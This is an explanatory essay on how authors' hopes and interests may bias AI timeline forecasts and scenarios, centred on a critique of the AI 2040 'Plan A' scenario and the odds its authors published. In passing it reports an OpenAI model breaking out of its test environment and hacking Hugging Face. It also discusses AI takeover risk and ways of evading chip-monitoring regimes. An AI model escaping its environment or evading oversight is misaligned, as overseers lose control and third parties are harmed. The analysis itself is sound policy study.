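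Two of the results suggest how wanting an outcome might affect the judgment of someone who knows a lot about AI. In one experiment, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant did better at estimating numbers of dots. They became too hopeful only after they learned who had won the first round, so their preference seems to have biased them only once they had some evidence. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran themselves, people were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, perhaps because they thought mainly about their teammate and forgot that the opponent would find the questions just as easy or hard. An author who badly wants a treaty on AI may likewise focus on the obstacles and underrate its chances.

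People may not want a prize of a few dollars strongly enough for an experiment to reveal much. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) therefore studied fans of American professional football, who already had strong wishes, in *Hope Over Experience*. In each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game, and they were paid small amounts that shrank as their errors grew. The researchers analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

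Fans picked their favourite team to win 69 percent of the time, although those teams won half of their games. When bookmakers' figures implied an even contest, about 70 percent of a team's fans picked it. After the researchers allowed for team quality and how well people knew the teams, fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. Fans got better with experience at telling which games their team would win, but their lean towards it was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

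Some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty without believing it would win. But people also tended to pick teams they merely liked, and the tendency was stronger in weeks when they wanted a win more. Simmons and Massey (2012) later found that it persisted even with large payments for accuracy. Still, the fans weren't randomly assigned to teams, and they were picking winners, the kind of answer in which the card players also showed a bias.

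In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price at a later date. He randomly assigned them to be "farmers," who earned more if the price turned out high, or "bakers," who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. With a few real pounds at stake, the farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than the bakers', a gap of about 4 percent of the possible price range of £4,000 to £16,000.

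Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 didn't shrink the gap. The gap was wider for charts that left people less sure, and more confident students were more biased. Mayraz concluded that people don't, as some economic models assume, choose a comfortable amount of bias and reduce it when it costs them more money.

His task comes closest to what authors do when they predict when advanced AI will arrive. An author choosing among titotal's six curves for AI progress is much like a student looking at a wheat chart. The football fans were more like authors in how much they cared and knew, but they found out every week whether they had been right. An author of AI scenarios has strong wishes and ambiguous evidence, and may wait years for feedback. None of these experiments combined all three conditions. They also left out colleagues and outside reviewers, who might correct an author's bias,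 or strengthen it if they share the author's hopes.

### Does AI always arrive just in time?

One way to look for wishful thinking in AI predictions is to compare the predicted dates with the predictors' lifespans. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people tend to predict exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, which he called the "Maes-Garreau law". He had heard that the computer scientist Pattie Maes once plotted public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and that the dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

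Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked the law against a collection of published predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For 55 of them, the researchers could estimate the predictor's year of death, which they compared with the predicted year. The two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22 percent).

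The research project AI Impacts tested a version of the same collection in another way. If people chose dates to match the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten. But the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero.

This rules out one specific kind of wishful thinking but leaves looser kinds open. A 30-year-old who wants to live to see human-level AI would be as happy with a prediction of 20 years as with one of 50. As AI Impacts notes, human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying, whereas copying one's mind might, so the law could hold for predictions about mind copying but not for predictions about human-level AI.

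Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever the predictor happened to be writing. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes the predictor's work look relevant while leaving little risk that anyone will prove it wrong during his career. If so, the wish at work is the wish to be believed, and it would affect enthusiasts and alarmists equally. (Another of their findings, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains and they accept.)

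The habit may persist. In a spring 2026 survey of experts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, or 24 years away. Forecast timelines had become much shorter in the years before, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether forecasters were responding to progress or continuing the old pattern.

### Why groups disagree

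That survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The panel puts the same questions to AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as to the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The figures below come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from its next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

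| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

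Superforecasters are the group most hopeful about AI and also expect the most harm from it, while the public is the least hopeful and expects the least harm. Wishful thinking would produce the opposite pattern. A simpler reading is that the groups disagree about how much AI will matter, and that people who expect it to matter more expect both more benefit and more harm. Experts also don't expect only good outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters think people's life satisfaction will hardly change.

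These are comparisons between groups, though. Within each group, the hopeful individuals might still expect less harm than their gloomier colleagues.

The panel gives some evidence about whether working in the industry makes people expect faster progress. In its first three surveys, in 2025, the institute compared the answers of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers in pairs. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of the five leading AI companies, so the surveys give little evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems.

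The heads of those companies do stand apart. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of January 2025, they gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2026. They stand to gain commercially from that belief, but they also have the best view of the next generation of models. Outsiders can't tell from the date alone whether commercial interest or inside knowledge produced the forecast.

Self-selection can make groups differ in their beliefs about AI even if neither evidence nor wishes change anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 think AGI is close. Half of those 100 join AI laboratories because they think the work is urgent, and a tenth of the other 900 join too. The laboratories then employ 140 people, of whom 36 percent think AGI is close, compared with 6 percent of the researchers outside. The same thing happens at organisations that warn about AI and in forecasting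 groups. 80,000 Hours notes that members of one such group, Samotsvety, were more interested in AI than ordinary superforecasters were.

Following the same people over time partly avoids this problem. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. Their hopes for AI probably changed little in those nine months, while the technology changed a lot, so new evidence is the more likely cause.

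Neither group has a clearly better record yet. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. The panel's forecasts of recent AI progress were too low, even if a wish for rapid progress raised them. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. By 8 May a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

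### The author who predicts what he dreads

Kokotajlo fears what superhuman AI will do and Amodei hopes for a great deal from it, yet in early 2025 their forecasts were nearly the same. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, and Amodei said that AI would surpass almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. (FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts both men's forecasts over time.) Hope for the outcome can't explain both dates, unless hope made Amodei's earlier and fear happened to make Kokotajlo's earlier by the same amount.

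A wish they share could explain both. People who have given their careers to AI may like to think they live at the decisive moment, and both men want governments to act soon. The most familiar charge against Kokotajlo is that he exaggerates a danger so that people will do something about it. But deliberate exaggeration would be dishonesty rather than bias, because it wouldn't change what he believes. It would also be risky for someone who publishes dates. Kokotajlo's team announced that its median dates were later than the one in its title, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to alarm people.

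Another possibility is that the author thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. A smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast is a nuisance, and one that stays silent during a fire is a disaster, so a sensible designer accepts many false alarms. The same reasoning can change the date an honest author names, if she has to name only one. Say that every year by which the date is too late costs *a*, because people prepare too slowly, and every year by which it is too early costs *b*, because they prepare too soon. The expected cost is lowest at the date by which the event has this probability of having happened:

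*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If naming too late a date is as bad as naming too early a date, the formula gives one half, so the best date is the median. If too late is three times as bad as too early, it gives one quarter, so the best date is the 25th percentile. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts on the panel put a 50 percent chance on its arriving by 2050 and a 25 percent chance on its arriving by 2039. An author who shared their beliefs could therefore name 2039, eleven years before her own median, without any error of judgment. She would mislead readers only if she let them think 2039 was her median.

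The argument justifies planning around an early date, but not considering that date more probable. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance may reasonably want governments to spend heavily on preventing it, but if she says 20 percent because the stakes are so high, she counts them twice, once in the probability and again in the decision.

An author who predicts a disaster he dreads may simply have followed the evidence. Readers tend to find such a prediction persuasive because it goes against the author's wishes, and it does count against the simplest form of desirability bias, in which people think an outcome likely because they want it. But it is weaker evidence than it seems. Many people would dread an AI takeover but think it impossible, and they write about something else. So nearly everyone who publishes a scenario of AI disaster will both dread it and think it likely,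 however they came to think so.

Dread might also raise an estimate directly. Krizan and Windschitl mention that people may avoid overstating the chances of something they want, for fear of disappointment. The card experiments don't show that people generally brace for the worst in this way, since the effects on stated probabilities went in both directions and cancelled out.

### What would prove bias in a single author

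The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris argued in 2014 that much of what researchers call bias is consistent with rational updating, which means revising a belief by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Two careful people can read the same evidence and revise their beliefs by very different amounts if they trust its source differently.

Suppose two analysts each think there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its maker then publishes a reassuring safety report. Both think the company would publish such a report 90 percent of the time if the model were safe. The first analyst trusts the company and thinks it would do so only 20 percent of the time if the model were dangerous, while the second thinks it would do so 80 percent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the first should lower her estimate of the danger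 to about 9 percent and the second to about 28 percent. If the second analyst works for a group that warns about AI, a critic will accuse her of dismissing good news, even though her arithmetic is correct.

A lopsided reaction to evidence proves little about wishful thinking, because it can come from trusting some sources more than others. A wish could have shaped that trust too. Mayraz grants that rational explanations also fit many earlier findings. His own experiment avoids this problem because he assigned participants to be farmers or bakers, which determined the outcome they hoped for. Both groups saw the same charts and had no reason to trust them differently. Researchers can't assign hopes to people who write about AI, so proof that those hopes shape which futures they find plausible has to come from somewhere else.

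One source of evidence is a long record of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Suppose an author gave a 70 percent chance to each of 20 unrelated outcomes that she wanted. About 14 should happen. If only eight do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer about once in 200 times. She might still be overconfident about everything, so a critic also needs her forecasts of outcomes she didn't care about. The football researchers made the same comparison between fans' picks for their favourite team and their picks for other teams. If the author is accurate about the outcomes she didn't care about but too hopeful about the ones she wanted, her forecasts lean towards what she wants.

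A change of view without new evidence would also suggest that preferences affect judgment. For example, an author's estimate of the danger might fall in the month she took a job at an AI company, while the estimates of colleagues who knew the same things did not change. Even then, she may have learned something confidential at the new job, and one author's change could be a coincidence.

In the most direct test, a colleague gives the author a set of technical findings with the conclusions removed. She rates how strong each one is before learning whether it makes her preferred future more or less likely. Later she rates a similar set with the conclusions attached. If she becomes stricter only about the unwelcome findings, her general caution and her view of the sources cannot explain the change.

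## Scenarios that recommend a future and call it plausible

When an author openly describes the future she wants, readers still have to work out how likely that future is and which parts of it are wishes. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a good case to study because its authors recommend one part of the story, predict the rest, and have published odds.

### What happens in Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the next year the president proposes a deal that China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. In the meantime, all new training stops, though companies can keep running the models they already have.

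In 2030 the countries in the deal agree on four principles. They will slow down whenever they need more time to be sure a system is safe. They will let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. They will require "total research transparency", which means publishing what happens in the data centres that train new models while keeping customers' conversations private. They will also keep progress reversible.

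Reversibility matters because a broken deal could be more dangerous than no deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast. If the world built a hundred times as many chips during the deal and then resumed racing, research would run roughly ten times as fast as it did in the original race. So in the scenario, each new data centre has a switch that lets either government destroy it. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each would destroy its machines before the rival could seize them.

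AI matches top human experts in 2035, and the governments pause at that level while those AIs work on making stronger systems trustworthy. In 2040 humans hand much of their control to AIs, and work towards superintelligence resumes, ten years after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Even with the delay, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and by 2036 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

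### Which parts are predictions

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the plan but regard its effects as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. Kokotajlo and colleagues are therefore assuming that America makes the offer and predicting that China accepts it.

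The forecasts are conditional on the United States making the offer. Nobody can score them unless it does, and the authors think it probably won't, so most of their predictions for the 2030s are unlikely to be tested. Events will test the forecasts in the early chapters, where Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 and the data centres under construction in 2028 cost twice the American military budget.

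The assumption also extends well beyond one offer in 2029. The United States has to keep admitting foreign inspectors through the elections of 2032 and 2036, and share the new wealth through a "citizen's dividend" as jobs disappear. Alexander concedes that readers may wonder where the political will comes from. He writes that the team's "excuse" is that AI forecasting tools will help voters and politicians see where their choices lead.

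### What the odds imply

Five of the six authors estimated the chance that Plan A happens, and Hamamoto reports that their answers ranged from 3 to 15 percent. All five thought Plan D, in which companies keep racing at nearly full speed, was the most likely, and gave it a chance of between 25 and 50 percent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview from late July 2026, gives the authors' estimate for Plan A as 5 to 20 percent.

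The higher range probably has two causes. It covers "Plan A (or something like it)", which is a broader event and so a more probable one. At least one author had also changed his mind. Lawfare's interviewer said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent, and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Since his 15 percent was the top of the original range, his revision by itself explains most of the rise at the upper end. (Neither range is a margin of error. Each runs from the most doubtful author to the most hopeful.)

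A deal could also fail after the two governments sign it. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the team's estimate that the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of breaking down, or of being badly weakened, in its first ten years. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has put the risk at 35 to 40 percent within the first five. If both figures describe the same risk, a deal that survives its first five years has a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five, so the team must expect the first five years to be more dangerous than the next five.

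History gives little reason to think 48 percent is too pessimistic. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, though START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, writes that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties.

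Lifland also estimated how things would turn out if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. He gave Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by AIs that don't share human aims, and a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. Combining these estimates gives the following:

| Chance that Plan A happens | Chance that it happens and the deal holds for ten years | Chance that it happens and leads to a great future |
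| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 8.4% |

The last column multiplies the first by 42 percent. It leaves out the 48 percent because Lifland's figure is for the plan as attempted, and so should already account for deals that fail. The result is only a rough estimate because it combines one author's view of the outcome with other authors' views of adoption. The specific story, with superintelligence in 2040 and every intermediate step on schedule, is even less likely.

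Someone can accept all of these numbers and still campaign for the plan. Lifland gives the race in Plan D a 10 percent chance of a great future, compared with 42 percent for the deal in Plan A. If campaigners could shift ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of a great future would rise by about three points, and the chance of avoiding a takeover by nearly five. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but the argument holds even if they are far off. The authors put these odds in a supplement and wrote only "plausible enough to aim for" in the announcement, so many readers will never see them.

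### Richard Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, consulted part-time for the AI Futures Project for a year, mostly criticising drafts of *AI 2040*. The team acted on some of his criticisms, then asked him to publish the rest alongside the scenario. He published them as "Selective Optimism", disclosing that the project had paid him and had not reviewed the piece.

Ngo calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. The format can show how the details of a good future might fit together, but *AI 2040* leaves out both futures its authors think unrealistic and futures they dislike. Readers therefore can't tell whether an event is there because the authors want it or because they think nothing better is achievable. Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040, which could be the best outcome the authors can imagine,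 the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought easiest to persuade people to accept. He would want a much slower handover, because ordinary people couldn't understand and consent to such a change within two or three years.

Other statements by the team and its collaborators settle the status of a few events, and they turn out to be a mixture:

| Event in *AI 2040* | Why it is there |
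| --- | --- |
| The president offers China a deal | The authors recommend it |
| China accepts | The authors think China would, given its interests |
| Americans receive a dividend of $45,000 each in 2032, and people elsewhere average $1,200 | The authors call the gap "a concession to political reality" and don't consider it fair |
| An explosive advance in AI begins soon after the 2040 handover | "Narrative flow", according to Alexander, who would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it |

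The last row supports Ngo's complaint about the title. He had advised the team to remove every date after the deal, because the pace after that should depend on research and on what citizens want. He expects many people to remember only that the authors recommend giving AIs power by 2040.

Ngo also argues that choosing how optimistic to be is a political act. To use invented numbers, suppose safety campaigners have a 5 percent chance of winning a 30-year delay and a 10 percent chance of winning a 10-year delay. If the best-known campaigners publish the 10-year delay as their ideal, officials may treat it as the extreme position and bargain down from there, making a 30-year delay even less likely. Ngo worries about this kind of effect. *AI 2040* depicts "five centuries in five years" of scientific progress. He doubts that anyone wants this, yet even the people most worried about AI now seem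 to be asking for it.

One early news report gives his worry some support. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. Their position is less fatalistic. They include an indefinite halt, Plan S, among their options, and one of them wrote in the launch discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A" (Kokotajlo and colleagues). They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a halt to break down eventually. Axios turned their judgement about which deal would last longer into a claim about what is possible.

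Many readers also took the slowdown ending of the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, for the future its authors hoped for, but Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that it was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

A reader replied to Ngo that the appendices do discuss which policies are desirable and which are merely feasible. That helps careful readers, but others will usually guess what the authors want rather than read a 90-page document and more than a dozen supplements to find out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists mixing realism with aspiration among the common objections, and thinks it a good sign that many of the objections are symmetrical. But complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a scenario is about right, because critics who find the plan too slow and critics who find it too fast could both be correct that nobody will adopt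 it.

### Assuming the hardest step

Friedman accepts that the authors are honest about their odds, but he objects that a scenario can't "stress-test" a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He thinks the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no deal that both prefer to having none, because they would disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research, and who inspects military sites. Better inspection can reveal cheating, but it can't get either country to accept a division of power it finds unacceptable.

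The central difficulty is that China's losing position in the race makes its acceptance of a deal easier to believe but the American offer harder to believe. Alexander explains that China would plausibly agree because an enforced tie would be in its favour. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, also starts from China's losing position and concludes that slowing everyone else down is China's "net advantage". Under the rules of the story, only China's side has to be believable.

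Research transparency raises a similar problem within the United States. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee supports the idea but calls it a very tall order, because the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their trade secrets and would lose much of its lead over China. Friedman adds that an American president can't simply order this, since Congress, courts and states all have a say and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He reads Plan A as assuming that America can command industry the way China does, and that China would be as open to audits as America.

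It is fair to test a plan's effects without testing whether anyone will adopt it, just as engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand before the council votes to pay for it. But a bridge doesn't need a new vote every year after it is built, whereas the deal needs political support throughout the 2030s. The authors would have to show why each new president and each Chinese leader would stay in, and Friedman says they offer aspiration instead. His own proposal starts smaller, with crisis hotlines, narrow inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw.

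Kokotajlo has conceded part of this. He told Lawfare that he may regret that nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation is probably easier to get and would make the deal easier. In August 2026, less than a month after publishing the scenario, the team proposed several such measures.

### What scenario scrutiny can catch

The authors chose a story because they think writing out a plan step by step exposes hidden optimism. In this method, which they call "scenario scrutiny", you try to write a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and treat it as a red flag if you can't. At each step you ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. The AI Futures Project compares the result to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough on its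 own to win the contract.

Their best example is the crash research programme they added to *AI 2040* after noticing that much of the technology for checking a pause didn't yet exist. This also changed their real advice, and funding this research is now among the first things they ask governments to do. A short policy paper could have recommended "a verified pause" without anyone noticing the gap.

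The method is good at finding missing steps but much weaker at judging how hard they are. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Yet in the story the world goes from early prototypes to near-total accounting of AI chips in about three years. Including the programme made the plot consistent, but that doesn't show whether three years is enough.

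Outsiders can examine a scenario's weaknesses further than its authors do. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the chips built up during the deal would allow a very fast race if someone breaks it. The team had foreseen this danger, which is why the data centres have switches. But Davidson says a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the switches and get troops ready to defend its sites, and that even a few days' delay in destroying its chips could be fatal. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to search for holes in the monitoring. He suggests keeping every country's military away from its own data centres.

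Another reader, who like the first had no reason to protect the plan, objected that the team's transparency rule conflicts with its principle of reversibility. Once researchers in a hundred countries have learned an algorithm, governments can't undo that the way they can switch off a data centre.

Kokotajlo wants policymakers to go on to war games, in which someone tries to break the plan. His example is the Japanese preparation for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, he says, the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans wouldn't know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they did roughly what the officer had done.

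Premises that every author shares are the hardest to catch. Ngo thinks the team is too sure that AI's abilities will grow explosively once it automates research, given how modest its effects on daily life have been compared with its test scores. Kokotajlo denies that they assumed this uncritically and replies that AI company revenue has grown faster than he predicted. Whoever is right, writing a story that assumes superintelligence in 2030 can't show the writers that it will actually arrive in 2050. Asking whether everyone in the story is following their interests also misses some assumptions. One commenter objected that governments sometimes act on ego or whim, and a reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked why the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, which he thought would be popular with voters.

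The method also can't rank plans fairly when one team writes all the scenarios. The short scenarios for rival plans got less detail than Plan A. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors in, and in Plan A they succeed because it will. This is a reasonable way to define the plans, but it doesn't show whether a real president would admit the inspectors. Someone who worked on the project wrote that he had seen better plans than Plan A, but none written up in such detail. People tend to find a future more likely when they can picture it, so the extra detail gives Plan A an advantage unrelated to its merits.

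The project suggests that when you judge a small policy, you ask how far you had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" before the policy made a difference. An author could apply the same test to a large plan by listing every choice the scenario assumes and the chance of each, much as the Shell planner Pierre Wack counted the miracles a future needed. *AI 2040* comes with odds for the plan as a whole, which is more than most proposals offer, but a single figure of 3 or 15 percent doesn't show which of the assumed choices is least likely.

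### Does depicting a race encourage one?

Publishing a scenario can change the future it describes. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believe it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and causes the failure. It is self-defeating if people believe it and therefore prevent it. *AI 2027* was written in the hope that this would happen.

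Ngo fears that the team's scenarios could help bring about the race they describe. He argues that AI will disrupt the United States and China at home well before superintelligence arrives. Each American party will fear the other's control of AI, and Chinese leaders will fear losing their own power, so both governments might choose caution for their own reasons. He thinks writers who treat a race as natural make that caution look naive. He compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reasoned his way to favouring a preventive nuclear war with the Soviet Union, though the two powers ended up avoiding one without any grand plan.

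Whether a story can do this depends on what each government stands to gain, as a simple game shows. The numbers are invented and say how good each result is for one government:

| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We are cautious | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is racing, the expected value of caution is 10(1 − *p*) and that of racing is 7(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, so caution is better when *p* is below one half. A popular story that raised officials' estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 percent would lead a cautious government to race, and if it had the same effect on both sides, both would race and the story would come true.

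If the 7 were 12, racing against a cautious rival would have a higher payoff than caution on both sides, and racing would be the better choice whatever *p* is. A story about a race would then do no harm, because the governments would race anyway, and only a deal that changed the payoffs could stop them.

The team's beliefs are closer to Ngo's version than its framing suggests. Kokotajlo thinks that a country which races to superintelligence will most likely lose control of it, so racing shouldn't be worth 12 to anybody. He told Lawfare that he writes about a race because Washington already thinks that way, and that Ngo may be right that it would be better to deny the premise. Whether it would be better depends on what officials believe and how much a scenario influences them, which neither man has measured. Some people in Washington, such as the hawks at the National Institute for Public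 Policy, hold the adversarial view for their own reasons.

It is similarly difficult to give odds for hopeful scenarios. One commenter told Kokotajlo that the chance of his "wishlist" was surely too low to be worth thinking about. If everyone whose help the plan needs reasons this way, the low estimate becomes partly self-fulfilling. But an author who encourages them by quoting a higher number than he believes is misleading them. Authors therefore have a motive to say "plausible", which encourages people without committing to a number. To their credit, Kokotajlo and colleagues also published the numbers.

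In the month *AI 2040* came out, Kokotajlo's estimate rose and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting government power to slow AI development. But news also broke that month of AI models hacking real companies, and those incidents might have moved opinion just as far without the scenario.

### Asking for hopeful futures

Other organisations have deliberately looked for good futures. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest with prizes for the best accounts of life in 2045. Entries had to describe a world where artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, there had been no major wars, and the future looked bright. Entrants had to invent a path to that world. The AI Futures Project instead fixed what America does and then predicted the outcome. Kokotajlo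 still puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent.

A prize for stories with happy endings may bring out possibilities that people had neglected, because writers find disasters easier to dramatise. But the entries can't show how probable those possibilities are, since the rules exclude stories that end badly.

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two futures that the organisation calls both desirable and realistic. In "Tool AI", people get many of the hoped-for benefits from controllable and often narrow systems that don't replace human judgement. In "d/acc", they speed up decentralised, democratic and defensive technology. The Tool AI scenario explores what happens if "we choose to scale tools, not agents". As of late 2026 the leading companies are selling agents and competing to make them more independent, so judging how realistic that future is would have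 to start with how anyone could get them to stop.

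## What the publishers of AI scenarios stand to gain

Outsiders can rarely tell what an author hopes for, but they can often find out an organisation's interests, such as what an AI company sells, which laws a campaign group wants and sometimes which shares a fund owns. These interests can make published scenarios lean one way even if they never distort anyone's judgement. Suppose ten employees of an AI company each write an honest essay about the 2030s, five of them hopeful and five gloomy. If the company publishes only the hopeful ones, readers will get a one-sided impression even though every essay is sincere.

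So a reader has to ask both whether the author is sincere and whether the same text would have been published if the future it describes were unlikely.

### How far a text should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives some future a 20 percent chance, and an organisation then publishes a text announcing that future. Let F be the future and T the publication of the text. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate:

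P(F given T) = P(F) × P(T given F) / [P(F) × P(T given F) + P(not F) × P(T given not F)]

Suppose a reader thinks a future has a 20 percent chance of coming, and an organisation would publish a scenario describing it 60 percent of the time if it is coming and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance that the future is coming and the organisation publishes is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance that the organisation publishes at all is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. Once the scenario is published, the reader should raise their estimate to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 percent.

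| Publisher | Would publish if the future is coming | Would publish if it isn't | Reader moves from 20% to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains from the text either way | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Has some interest in the text | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Loses by publishing | 30% | 5% | 60% |

How strongly a published scenario counts as evidence depends only on the ratio between the two middle columns. The publisher who loses by publishing is the least likely to publish, but its scenario is the strongest evidence, because that publisher would be six times as likely to publish if the future it describes were coming as if it were not.

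In the first row the reader stays at 20 percent. An interest can make a text worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the future less likely. To go below 20 percent, she would need a reason to think the organisation publishes more often when the future isn't coming. For example, a company with a disappointing product may need an inspiring essay more than a company whose product sells well without one. If the company would publish 60 percent of the time when the future isn't coming and 40 percent of the time when it is, she should drop to 14 percent. But she needs evidence of that pattern, and the fact that the company has something to sell isn't enough.

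Agreement among publishers is also weaker evidence when they share an interest. Consider a reader who gives a scenario a 20 percent chance, and who thinks a laboratory is 60 percent likely to publish an essay presenting it if it will happen and 40 percent likely if it won't. If she treats essays from five laboratories as independent evidence, her estimate will rise to 65 percent. If all five publish for the same commercial reason, the essays are worth about as much as one, and her estimate should rise only to about 27 percent.

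This reasoning applies only to the fact that somebody published. A calculation or measurement in the text is equally good evidence whoever supplied it. titotal could test the curve in *AI 2027*'s timeline model without knowing who paid for it. The percentages here are invented, and nobody can measure them for a real company, but they show that it helps to look for signs of what a publisher would have written if the world were different.

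### The laboratories

Laboratories gain when investors, customers and job applicants believe that powerful AI is close and mostly good. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives several reasons for having said little about AI's benefits. He worries about sounding like a propagandist, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a traders' phrase for promoting what you already own. He also thinks he can achieve more by writing about risks, because market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he writes, whereas the risks depend on what people do. He wrote the hopeful essay anyway because he thought people needed something to fight for.

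Amodei's hopeful predictions about disease and poverty depend on conditions that a reader can easily forget. He describes the world "if everything goes right" and assumes that powerful AI comes reasonably soon. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Because he assumes the timing, the essay gives no evidence about it, however real the cures seem by the end.

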